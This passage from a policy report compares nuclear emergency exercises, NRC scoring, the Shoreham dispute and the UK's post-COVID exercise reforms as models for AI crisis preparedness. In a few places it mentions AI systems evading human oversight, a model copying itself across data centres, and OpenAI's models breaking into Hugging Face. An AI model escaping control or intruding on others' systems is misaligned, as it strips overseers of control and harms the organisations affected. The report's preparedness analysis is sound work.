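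There are few frontier developers, so an AI exercise would be easier to organize than GridEx, but participants would be harder to keep anonymous. When hundreds of organizations take part, NERC can describe a mistake without revealing who made it. If only six AI companies took part and the report described one that needed nine hours to find someone with the authority to stop a training run, people would start guessing which company it was.

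## What changes when a regulator grades the exercise?

GridEx is voluntary, but owners of American nuclear power plants have to hold emergency exercises to keep their operating licenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a reactor if its owner isn't prepared for an accident. That power makes companies take part and correct their mistakes. But the companies do much of the grading themselves, and the license gives the NRC no power over a local government that refuses to join in.

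### Why exercises became a license condition

Until 1979 the NRC focused on plant design. States and towns could plan for an accident at a nearby reactor, but the NRC issued licenses without requiring such plans. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Congress responded to what it saw as poor planning and coordination between the plant's owner and local governments, according to an appeals court decision that the NRC (1988) sent to its licensing judges.

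President Jimmy Carter put FEMA in charge of coordinating plans for the area around each plant that December. In 1980 Congress tied new licenses to emergency planning, and the NRC wrote a matching rule. A new plant could not run at full power until the NRC found "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken." A company that had spent billions of dollars on a reactor therefore had a strong reason to prepare.

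The NRC judges the company, including whether its staff can recognize an accident and warn the authorities. FEMA judges whether state and local governments can protect the public, for example by sounding sirens and sending buses. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1986) explains that FEMA passes its conclusions to the NRC, which considers them in its licensing decision. If a county performs badly, the NRC can penalize only the plant.

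### One exercise, step by step

Every nuclear plant and the governments around it must exercise their emergency plans every two years. The graded exercise was annual until a Virginia power company petitioned the NRC in 1992 to make it less frequent. The steps below follow the current rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

The company sends the NRC its scenario at least 60 days before the exercise. During the exercise, the control room crew sees signs of a simulated failure and has to classify the emergency by its severity. The crew must declare it promptly and may not wait in the hope of fixing the fault first. After the declaration, the company has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. It also recommends protective actions, such as telling people downwind to stay indoors or leave.

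Other employees staff the plant's emergency centers, where they diagnose the failure, send repair crews, estimate how much radiation might escape, and brief the press. Officials outside the plant decide what to tell the public. Their warning system should be able to reach people within about ten miles in about 15 minutes, but residents don't have to take part in the exercise.

After the exercise, the company must hold a formal critique and correct every weakness it identifies, while FEMA evaluates the state and local response. In the 1980s, FEMA called its most serious findings "deficiencies", and one was enough for FEMA to judge an area unprepared. Lesser problems still had to be corrected, and some improvements were optional.

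The NRC requires a remedial exercise if, after consulting FEMA, it can't find reasonable assurance that the public would be protected, or can't tell whether the plant's staff have kept their skills. State and local governments must take part as much as needed to show they have corrected the problems. If the NRC finds preparedness inadequate and nobody corrects the problem within four months, the commissioners decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. American AI developers don't need an operating license, so a regulator would have nothing comparable to withhold.

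### Can the staff guess the scenario?

The company writes its own scenario, so its employees might learn what to expect. If every exercise ended with a large release of radiation, for example, they might recommend an evacuation before their instruments justified one. The NRC calls this "preconditioning" and requires companies to vary their scenarios. Over eight years, a plant's exercises must include:

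- an attack on the plant
- an accident with little or no release of radiation, so that the public needs no protection
- an emergency that starts at one of the two most serious levels or quickly reaches one
- the plant's strategies for coping when an explosion or fire destroys a large area
- help from outside organizations, such as fire departments

The no-release scenario tests restraint, since an unnecessary evacuation can also hurt people.

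The rotation makes scenarios less predictable but doesn't eliminate the problem. There are normally only four of these exercises in eight years, so a plant that has not simulated an attack in the first three must do so in the fourth. A company could also simulate an attack at the start of one cycle and the end of the next, about 14 years apart. The NRC (2012) told its inspectors that it expected companies not to do this, and that two attack exercises in a row should not both end with little or no release.

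### How the NRC scores a plant

The NRC also keeps a running score for each plant. Each time staff must classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective actions counts as an "opportunity," and the score is the percentage of opportunities over the past two years in which they acted correctly and on time. It covers drills, exercises and real emergencies. NRC staff insisted on counting a real emergency even if the company later retracts its declaration, because real declarations are "a true test."

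The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) estimates that a plant with one reactor has about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 in two years. The table uses the NRC's typical mix of tasks with hypothetical results.

| Task | Opportunities | Correct and on time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the emergency | 50 | 47 |
| Notify the authorities | 50 | 46 |
| Recommend protective actions | 10 | 8 |
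| Notify the authorities of the recommendation | 10 | 9 |
| **Total** | **120** | **110** |

The score is 110 ÷ 120, or 91.7 percent. A score of at least 90 percent is "green", and the company can manage its own corrections under routine inspection. A score below 90 percent is "white", and the NRC increases its oversight. A score below 70 percent is "yellow", and the NRC gets involved in the corrections. There is no "red" level because NRC staff saw no basis for tying a particular score to a mandatory shutdown.

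Combining the tasks in one score can hide a serious weakness. A plant that got all ten recommendations wrong but did everything else perfectly would also score 91.7 percent, even though a wrong recommendation could send people into the path of the radiation. The NRC considered separate scores but decided there were too few opportunities to support them. It also argued that the tasks depend on the same training, equipment and procedures.

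A similar score could be useful for AI companies. For July 2026, a regulator could have recorded two failures by OpenAI, one for misclassifying its first security incident and one for not notifying Hugging Face on time.

### Are the pass rates too high?

NRC staff based the 90 percent threshold on inspection reports from 1994 to 1997. They counted 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96 percent. The true rate may have been lower, because they estimated the number of opportunities and counted each one as a success unless an inspector reported a problem.

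They then subtracted what they called a standard deviation, 9.7 percentage points, and rounded up to 90 percent. They acknowledged that this might not be mathematically rigorous, and 9.7 points looks far too large. If mistakes were independent, the standard deviation for a plant with 120 opportunities would be √(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120), or about 1.7 points. Mistakes probably cluster in bad drills, which would make the standard deviation larger. Even so, a plant can do much worse than average and stay green.

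In the NRC's defense, it tested the score on data from 70 plants, and the plants the score flagged were generally already known to be getting worse at emergency preparedness. This supports the score only modestly, because the staff had used data from the same years to set the threshold.

Companies can also raise their scores by holding more drills. If the plant in the table made three more mistakes, its score would fall to 107 out of 120, or 89.2 percent. Two extra drills with eight opportunities each, all handled perfectly, would raise it to 123 out of 136, or 90.4 percent. Some NRC staff worried that extra drills would make the score less meaningful, and they discussed limiting how many opportunities could count. They eventually decided that rewarding extra drills was an advantage, because the goal was skilled employees and the score gave companies a reason to practice.

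This answer is fairly good, because classifying an emergency in a drill is close to doing it in a real one, so practicing for the test is mostly practicing for the job. It would be less convincing if the same few people did all the practicing. The NRC foresaw that a company could coach one team through "dress rehearsals" before the drill that counted, so it also tracks the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in the past two years. Some inspectors thought the 80 percent threshold was too low to mean much.

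Some of the scoring rewards careful paperwork. In a proposal to change the rules on notification forms, the nuclear industry's trade association complained that a plant could be marked down for a wrong entry in a field that another plant's form didn't include (NEI, 2018).

The NRC also relies on companies to judge most drills. Inspectors check whether a company's critiques find the weaknesses and whether the company corrects them. Before this system, a team of inspectors watched and judged one exercise every two years. The current approach covers many more drills and uses the same formula for every plant, whereas organizers can adapt HSEEP ratings. But it works only if inspectors can tell when a company has judged itself too leniently.

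### Shoreham and the county that refused

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had essentially finished its Shoreham nuclear plant in Suffolk County, New York, by 1983. That February, the county legislature rejected an emergency plan that the county's own officials had drafted, concluding that nobody could evacuate the area safely in time, and refused to take part in further planning. New York State declined to impose a plan. A federal appeals court later found the county's refusal lawful, according to ELR's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. Suffolk, County of* (1987).

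LILCO wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and carry out other government duties. GAO's *Emergency Planning* (1986) reports that the first review for FEMA found 34 inadequacies. LILCO corrected most of them, but a state court ruled that the company had no legal authority to control traffic or activate sirens. The county also made it a crime to simulate its officials' roles in an exercise the county had not approved.

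The exercise went ahead on February 13, 1986, with federal officials playing the missing state and county officials. FEMA found five deficiencies, including delays in sending out bus drivers, some of whom didn't know their routes. The dispute over legal authority affected about a third of the objectives.

FEMA had told the NRC beforehand that it would not make an overall finding unless the state and county took part. FEMA's regional director wanted to report that he could give no reasonable assurance of public safety. He resigned after the agency's director had that sentence removed.

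An NRC licensing board then held four months of hearings. In the NRC's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988), the board ruled that the exercise had revealed "fundamental flaws" that barred a full-power license until LILCO fixed them. Most of the flaws concerned communications, such as giving the public confusing information and the press wrong information. The board distinguished these widespread failures from isolated mistakes, which would not have blocked a license.

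The board had also ruled that the exercise tested too little of the plan. LILCO argued that opponents could challenge only the exercise's results, not its scope. An appeal board at the NRC (1988) disagreed, reasoning that an exercise of only a plan's strong points would obviously reveal no fundamental flaws. Allowing such challenges is a useful protection against easy tests, but the process was slow. A company must hold its first full exercise within the two years before it gets a full-power license, and LILCO's exercise had expired before the appeal board ruled.

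In 1987 the NRC made it easier to license a plant without local cooperation. A new rule let it presume that, in a real accident, officials would do their best to protect the public and would generally follow the company's plan. Opponents could offer evidence that officials would not follow the plan. Massachusetts, New York and others sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in September 1988, calling the NRC's prediction "supported by common sense." Officials probably would have tried to help, but nobody had shown that they could carry out a plan they had never rehearsed.

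LILCO held a second exercise in June 1988, and this time FEMA found reasonable assurance that the public could be protected, according to the NRC. The NRC's licensing board then settled the remaining disputes in LILCO's favor. The plant received its license in April 1989, but LILCO had already agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar (Lochbaum 2012, *Fission Stories #74*). The plant, on which LILCO had spent more than $5 billion, never operated commercially.

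The license gave the NRC power over LILCO, which badly wanted to take part, but none over the county. The county still won in practice because delay was so expensive. An AI licensing system could have a similar gap if it could make a developer rehearse, but not a foreign government or unlicensed cloud company whose help the developer would need.

### What lies beyond ten miles

Suffolk County's main objection was that Long Island's roads could not carry everyone who would try to leave. The exercises could not settle this, because no residents took part. Detailed evacuation plans also extend only about ten miles from a plant, but a severe accident can affect a much larger area. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the US government advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from the damaged reactors.

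The NRC answers that officials can extend a ten-mile plan if they need to. Radiation can contaminate food and water much farther away, and the NRC's rules also call for each state with a plant to practice protecting them at least once in every eight-year cycle. But extending an evacuation while the roads are filling up would be difficult. An exercise could test this by simulating wind that carries radiation to a town outside the zone. An AI exercise that stopped at the developer's own network would similarly leave the response beyond it untested.

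### Looser rules for new reactors

In 2023 the NRC adopted alternative emergency planning rules for small reactors and other new designs. A company can show through drills and exercises that it can perform the necessary functions, instead of meeting the detailed planning standards written for large plants. The planning zone can also be smaller if an accident would affect a smaller area.

The industry has proposed a different way to score these plants. A draft of NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) counts how many times a plant missed an objective in the past two years. A plant with no more than one miss is rated green, and one with two or more is rated yellow. Under the current score, a company can dilute a mistake by holding extra drills. Under the proposed one, extra drills wouldn't offset a miss but would create more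 chances for one, so a company might choose to hold fewer.

Larger plants may get similar options. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months, and in March 2026 officials said they were on schedule for the November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). On July 1 the NRC (2026) proposed allowing performance-based emergency planning for all types of reactors, with zones tailored to each plant. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider package would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism."

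Performance-based rules could improve preparedness if companies had to prove more in exercises and less on paper. The smaller zones are more worrying because fewer local governments might have to rehearse. If a zone ended at the plant's fence, FEMA might have no local evacuation plan to evaluate. That would be reasonable for a reactor that can't release dangerous amounts of radiation beyond its site, but it would make the public's safety depend more on the company's accident calculations.

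## How did the United Kingdom reform its exercises after COVID-19?

The British government plans to hold a large national exercise every year and has promised to publish the results. The public inquiry into COVID-19 had found that the government did not fully learn from the exercises it held before the pandemic. But the government rejected the inquiry's proposal for an independent body, set up by law, to assess its preparations. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the full report on Exercise Pegasus, in which thousands of people rehearsed a pandemic more than a year earlier.

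### Who runs the British program

Each serious risk in the UK has a "lead government department", normally the one that deals with the subject every day. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) gives the example of a national power cut. The energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity, while other departments would deal with the effects on services such as hospitals and schools. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government, would bring the response together. In each area, the emergency services, councils and health bodies plan together in a local resilience forum.

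Officials rank the most serious acute risks in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. If the likely impact of a risk rises substantially, it becomes a priority for the Cabinet Office's National Exercising Programme. This could bring a new risk into the program faster than FEMA's four-year list of priorities does.

The largest exercises, called Tier 1, involve ministers or senior officials from across the government, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, local responders, and some businesses and charities. Below Tier 1, departments hold their own smaller exercises. The government plans one Tier 1 exercise a year from 2026 to 2030, twice as often as US law requires of FEMA. However, the British schedule appears to be a policy and not a legal duty, so a later government could drop it without asking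 Parliament.

### What happened to the lessons of Cygnus

Britain had taken part in large exercises before COVID-19, including one linked to TOPOFF 3 in 2005. In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local resilience forums and prisons spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The evaluators concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. One concern was that hospitals expected to free up beds by discharging patients whom the social care system might be unable to look after.

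The exercise produced 22 recommendations, and officials had completed only eight when COVID-19 arrived. The government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. It did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, months after a newspaper obtained it, so for most of the time since the exercise, outsiders could not ask what had happened to the other 14 recommendations.

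The Inquiry published its first report in July 2024. According to a summary by REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute, chair Heather Hallett found several significant flaws in the system, including a poor approach to assessing risks and a failure to learn fully from past exercises and outbreaks.

Completing all 22 recommendations would have helped, but probably not enough. Cygnus opened in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the disease had already spread widely, so players did not practice spotting or containing the first cases. The Hurricane Pam exercise had a similar gap.

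### What the Inquiry asked for, and what it got

The government said it "broadly agrees" with the Inquiry. The table lists the Inquiry's main recommendations on exercises and scrutiny with the government's answers, which come from the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1 Report* (January 2025) and the July update quoted above.

| Subject | The Inquiry's recommendation | The government's answer |
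|---|---|---|
| Pandemic exercises | Hold a UK-wide one at least every three years | Agreed to regular exercises, starting in 2025, but did not accept a three-year minimum |
| Findings | Publish a report within three months of the end of every civil emergency exercise | Will publish for Tier 1 exercises, which may take up to 12 months |
| Action plan | Publish within six months, stating the specific steps and who will take them | Guidance advises agreeing on a plan within six months, with no firm promise to publish it |
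| Archive | Keep exercise reports, action plans and emergency plans in one UK-wide online archive | Still testing options in July 2025 |
| Outside scrutiny | Create an independent statutory body, with an interim version within 12 months | No new statutory body, but panels of experts |
| Leadership | Abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system, and put the Cabinet Office in charge | Keep lead departments, with the Cabinet Office as co-leader |

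Both sides allowed exceptions to publication for national security.

The government argues against a three-year minimum on the grounds that the annual Tier 1 exercise is also needed for other catastrophic risks. That is reasonable, and smaller exercises can provide some of the practice between large ones. But Cygnus and Pegasus were nine years apart, and a general promise of regular exercises would not rule out another gap that long.

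The disagreement over deadlines is narrower than it looks, because Cabinet Office guidance advises sending out an exercise report within three months, and the 12 months allow for further review before publication. The people who have to fix a problem could therefore hear about it long before the public does, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

The larger dispute was over who should check the government's preparations. Hallett wanted a legally separate body to assess the whole country's preparedness and advise on what it needed. The government chose instead to have the UK Resilience Academy, a training organization it launched in April 2025, convene panels of experts to study one major risk at a time. An outsider chairs each panel, and its members read plans and interview officials. The panels were due to start work in April 2026, and the government promised to publish their conclusions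 and its own response, except for anything secret.

Specialists in one risk may well ask better questions than a permanent body that has to cover every risk. The government also pointed out that it already answers to the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, and to a committee of Parliament. But the Cabinet Office instructs the academy to set up the panels, which then examine the Cabinet Office among other bodies. A future government could also stop convening the panels much more easily than it could abolish a statutory body.

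The government also made changes beyond exercises. In April 2025 it published the *Amber Book*, its guide to managing a crisis from the center, which states when and how the Cabinet Office leads. In July the government published the Resilience Action Plan, a broad strategy for government, businesses and households. The academy was to train more than 4,000 people a year for emergency roles, according to Healthcare Management's *Largest ever national pandemic response exercise planned*. The Cabinet Office also wrote internal plans for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when it should take over. These plans could prevent some of the confusion over roles that spoiled parts of TOPOFF, if the people named in them practice using them.

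### Exercise Pegasus

Pegasus was the first large test of these arrangements against a pandemic. The health department led it, and the UK Health Security Agency, which deals with infectious diseases, ran it. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and representatives of local resilience forums. A minister told Parliament that it would be the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

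The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. With this virus, players could not simply use the old influenza plan or repeat their COVID-19 response.

| Phase | Date |
|---|---|
| Emergence | September 18, 2025 |
| Containment | October 9, 2025 |
| Mitigation | October 30, 2025 |
| Recovery | Planned for summer 2026 |

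The three-week gaps suited a slow emergency, because the organizers could move the outbreak forward between sessions. The first two phases also covered the stages that Cygnus had left out. However, the gaps gave players time to recover and prepare, which they would not have in a real outbreak.

Pegasus also included a red team, a group assigned to challenge the official plans. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) reported that Scotland would use the exercise to test a new pandemic plan for social care, the service that had worried the Cygnus evaluators.

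Live play ended on November 5, 2025, according to a health minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control*. Counted from that date, the Inquiry's timetable would have required a public report by early February 2026 and an action plan by early May. Even the government's slower 12-month limit would have expired in early November 2026. Ministers could reasonably count from the end of the recovery phase instead, which would give them until the summer of 2027. They have promised the report sooner, in "winter 2026", but the commitment still allows the deadline to slip if an exercise runs long. NERC, by contrast, published its report on the 2025 GridEx in a little over three months.

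So far, the UK Government has published its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on early findings from Pegasus. It originally meant to publish the strategy in autumn 2025 but released it on March 25, 2026, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026). The strategy replaced an influenza strategy from 2011. Its commitments include drafting a bill with legal powers for different kinds of pandemic, building services for mass testing and contact tracing, and buying larger stocks of laboratory supplies, according to National Health Executive.

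The government sensibly used the findings before the formal report was finished, which was much quicker than the follow-up to TOPOFF 4. But the strategy also draws on the Inquiry and on COVID-19 itself, so without the Pegasus report it is hard to tell which commitments came from the exercise. The strategy also does not set out who does what in a pandemic. The government left that to separate response plans, which will need their own tests.

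### Who would lead if an AI system escaped control?

The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (House of Lords Library). In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, reported that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

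In February 2026 the Centre published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*. Gruetzemacher describes the Centre's 2026 study, by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, as examining gaps in how the government handles the risk. The nearest thing to an official reply was the answers to two parliamentary questions tabled on February 20.

When asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not say yes or no. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he replied that the 2025 register mentions AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a medium- to long-term challenge. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps its own register of AI risks, which does include loss of control.

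The "chronic" label matters because the rule that makes a worsening risk a priority for exercises is part of the assessment of acute risks. A scenario listed only in DSIT's register might never trigger that rule. "Chronic" is a fair general description, since many of the problems AI causes build up over years, but a model that copied itself into new data centers every few hours would be an acute emergency. The full assessment is classified and may already include an acute AI scenario.

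The other question was about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. DSIT's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, answered on March 5 that many experts take the possibility seriously and that the department's AI Security Institute was researching it (text on Parallel Parliament). The institute also helped develop the European tabletop exercises on criminal misuse of AI.

DSIT would therefore most likely be the lead department, with the Cabinet Office coordinating if the incident became catastrophic. The prime minister would decide when to move to a centrally run response. This arrangement makes sense once everyone knows that an AI system is responsible. But in the first hours, the incident might look like an ordinary cyberattack or a hostile state's work, and other departments might take charge before anyone thought to call DSIT. A Tier 1 exercise could test the handover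 to DSIT and show what happens if a minister wants to shut down a data center but lawyers can't find a legal power to do so.

Both answers came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the government's view may have changed since.

### Has follow-up improved, or only disclosure?

Disclosure has improved since Cygnus, whose results the government withheld for four years. The government announced the dates of Pegasus in advance, described the scenario to Parliament within days of the last session, and committed to publishing a report.

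Outsiders can also follow the Inquiry's recommendations more easily since the Cabinet Office launched a public dashboard in November 2025, which marks each recommendation as open or closed, according to the UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry implementation dashboard user guide* (2025). But "closed" does not always mean that the government did what the Inquiry asked. For example, Hallett recommended regular reports to Parliament with a cost-benefit analysis of each major risk and a list of accepted and rejected recommendations. The government closed that recommendation in July 2025, citing its annual statement to Parliament and its Resilience Action Plan, without mentioning a cost-benefit analysis. GAO's closed recommendations on FEMA raise a similar doubt, but GAO closed those as an outside auditor, while the UK government closed a recommendation about itself.

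In September 2026, the campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK rated the first 36 recommendations from the Inquiry's reports in *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*. It judged that 11 were on track, 13 showed moderate progress and six showed little. The government had rejected the other six. The group is not neutral, since it campaigned for the Inquiry and wants its recommendations carried out, but its four ratings are more informative than "open" and "closed". It also reports that the government fully implemented only about one in five of the more than 1,400 recommendations from some 30 earlier health inquiries. If that is right, publication alone has not been an effective way to get problems fixed.

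The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published on November 16, said the government appeared "complacent" and the country was underprepared. It found that existing plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time and leave businesses "on the fringes". The committee wants local resilience forums to have legal status and reliable funding, and companies and public services to have a legal duty to hold regular stress tests. If that duty covered AI developers and data centers, Britain could make private companies take part, which neither FEMA's program nor GridEx can do.

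There is little evidence so far that the new deadlines and scrutiny have led officials to fix more of the problems that exercises find. It may be too early to tell, since the panels are new and the Pegasus report is still due. That report will be more useful if it names an owner and a date for each correction, because the dashboard tracks the Inquiry's recommendations and was not designed to track those from exercises. The next national pandemic exercise will be a better test. It would take place by autumn 2028 under the Inquiry's timetable, but the government has not committed to a date.

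## Does repeated exercising improve real responses?

Exercises reliably improve what participants know and how confident they feel, and they sometimes improve a real response. There is hardly any evidence on whether repeating them helps. Researchers have evaluated many exercises, mostly in health care, but have followed very few participants into a real emergency. The 2017 Manchester Arena bombing is the case with the most evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Hospital staff credited a recent exercise with saving lives, but the police coordinated the response badly despite having held more than 100 exercises in two years.

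### Why it is hard to measure

Disasters are rare, so few organizations face one soon after an exercise. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* makes this point about American health emergencies. The United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, and it had plenty of anecdotes about better responses but little systematic data for comparing programs.

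Comparing places that run exercises with places that don't is also unreliable. A city that runs them often may have more money, more staff and a more interested mayor, and any of these could explain why it handled a flood well.

Most researchers therefore ask participants for their opinion straight after the exercise. For example, *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 percent of participants in a pandemic tabletop exercise in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared. They may have been right, but people who have just spent a day working with helpful colleagues would probably agree even if the exercise had not helped.

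Training researchers often sort such evidence into four levels: reaction, learning, behavior and results. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, added a level for performance during an exercise and counted how many of 13 studies measured each level. The middle column applies the levels to the deputy in the chlorine example.

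| Level | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The deputy found the exercise useful | 10 |
| Learning | She knows that the plan lets her approve a shelter warning | 10 |
| Performance in an exercise | She approves the warning promptly in an exercise | 8 |
| Behavior | She does the same in a real leak | 2 |
| Results | The county's real warnings go out sooner | 3 |

Only one of the 13 studies, the one from Manchester, covered a real emergency. The other study of behavior, from Sweden, recorded that participants had taken on roles such as preparedness coordinator.

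### What the reviews found

*What is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) is the broadest review, covering 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Participants gained better knowledge of procedures, more confidence, and a clearer idea of their own and their partners' roles. For organizations, the most commonly reported benefits were finding gaps in plans and having a chance to share lessons. It was unclear whether the improvements lasted or led to better responses, because few studies had measured either.

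Later reviews have not settled whether exercising improves real responses. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covers 29 papers, in which exercises were mostly judged by questionnaires, debriefings and tests. Mahdi and colleagues wrote that exercises are without doubt an "excellent tool" for improving disaster response, but questionnaires cannot support a claim that strong.

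Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies with useful advice on designing exercises. Ten each described a single exercise, and only six of the 15 reported enough to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

There is also some disagreement about whether exercises are good at finding gaps. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa rated the exercises lowest on this measure. However, countries that had exercised together reported that doing so improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. This evidence comes from a real emergency, but it relies on the countries' assessments of themselves.

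### Manchester's hospitals

In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester held two exercises on a draft plan that specified in advance the number and type of casualties each hospital should expect after a disaster. In the first, a tabletop exercise called Elsa, 108 people, mostly commanders, discussed how to handle about 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff handled 187 casualties in real time from a simulated bombing and gun attack at Manchester Airport.

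On May 22, a suicide bomber attacked a concert at the Manchester Arena. He killed 22 people, and 111 others needed hospital treatment, according to the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022).

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training 3.61 on average, against 3.06 for the other 50. This was the only statistically significant difference among 18 comparisons, but it was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation even after allowing for that many. The two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance (4.06 and 3.94) and to their organization's command and coordination (4.33 and 4.30).

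The exercises may still have helped. Both groups worked side by side that night, and people who had taken part in the exercises helped those who hadn't, so a survey comparing the two groups would miss any benefit that reached everyone.

The interviews are more convincing because they describe particular decisions. Socrates had shown that hospitals could cope with the patient numbers in the draft plan, so managers decided to use the plan after the bombing. This meant ambulance controllers did not have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. One interviewee had learned to keep operating rooms free for patients with head injuries, and did so. Staff had also fixed a problem with blood supplies that had come up in the exercise.

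Skryabina and colleagues relied on what staff remembered and chose to report, so they overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence." Three of the five researchers also worked in Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that ran them.

Of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. The numbers are small, and the exercises had different audiences. Prashanth and colleagues count this study as evidence for tabletop exercises, but respondents gave most of the credit to Socrates, which ran in real time. Nearly all AI crisis exercises have been tabletops, so the evidence from Manchester supports them less than it first seems to.

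### A hundred police exercises

The response at the arena itself went badly. The first paramedic took 19 minutes to reach the room where the bomb had exploded and was the only one there for the first 40 minutes, The Independent reported. The fire service, which had stretchers, took two hours and six minutes to arrive. The public inquiry found that 20 of the 22 people who died had injuries they could not have survived, according to BBC News (2022). It concluded that one of the other two, John Atkinson, could have survived with earlier treatment.

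*A Litany of Failure*, a commentary on the Manchester Arena Inquiry's report, notes that Greater Manchester Police held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the 2017 bombing. One of them, Winchester Accord, simulated a terrorist attack on a shopping center in May 2016. During the exercise, the force duty officer, who coordinates the first police response, was overwhelmed. The police had been testing whether the officer could work from headquarters instead of the control room, so they failed to recognize that the officer could be overwhelmed in any location.

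That year, a government inspector also warned a senior officer that the duty officer might have too much to do, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'*.

That is what happened in 2017. Within 26 minutes of the explosion, the duty officer was struggling to manage his different roles, and people had difficulty reaching him by phone. He had declared Operation Plato, the plan for a moving gun attack, without telling the other emergency services. The Independent reported that he told the inquiry he was not overwhelmed and had kept quiet on purpose because he feared the other services would hold back their crews. The inquiry's chair, Sir John Saunders, concluded that he "simply had too much to do" and called Winchester Accord a "significant missed opportunity."

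The fire service consistently left its control center out of exercises, so it missed chances to find weaknesses in how the three services communicated.

The findings of the hospital study and the inquiry are broadly compatible. The hospitals had recently practiced the plan they were about to use and had fixed some of its problems. The police exercise exposed perhaps the most important weakness in the police response, but officers misunderstood its cause and did not fix the weakness. The methods may also explain some of the contrast, since the researchers asked staff what had helped while the inquiry investigated what had gone wrong. Still, the number of exercises an organization has held is a poor measure of how prepared it is. The inquiry's recommendations call for more practice but also for "the right sort of practice," according to IFSEC Global.

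### Boston and London

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston had held large exercises with its police, fire and medical services in 2011 and 2012, and officials later credited those exercises.

The exercises may well have helped, but Boston had other advantages. The bombs went off close to a medical tent that was already staffed for the race, in a city with several major trauma centers. Hospitals were also about to change shifts, so they had extra staff. Nobody can say how many people would have died without the exercises.

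The evidence from London is much weaker. An unsigned text hosted by The Black Vault says that Britain's efficient response to the bombings of July 2005 was "due in part to the lessons learned" from TOPOFF 3 three months earlier. The text does not identify any of those lessons or describe a decision they changed. It may come from the US State Department, since it describes the department's work in detail and refers to it by its initials. If so, the claim comes from an agency that helped run the exercise.

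Taking part in TOPOFF 3 may have given British officials useful practice at working together. But London also had decades of experience with bombings by the Irish Republican Army, and its response in 2005 was uneven. Most emergency crews could not use their radios deep underground, a problem officials had known about since the 1987 fire at King's Cross station. Without a specific example like those from Manchester's hospitals, the claim is not good evidence that TOPOFF worked.

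### Does the third exercise add to the first?

Standing programs are based on the assumption that the benefits of practice accumulate, but very few researchers have tested this. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (Delbene, Mezini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of disaster training for nurses and nursing students, three of which are relevant here.

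In an American course that Scott and colleagues evaluated, teams went through a six-minute simulated disaster, watched a video of themselves, and then repeated the simulation. At least half the teams completed 23 of the 34 tasks on the first attempt and 31 on the second. The scenario was the same both times, so the teams may have improved just because they remembered what was coming.

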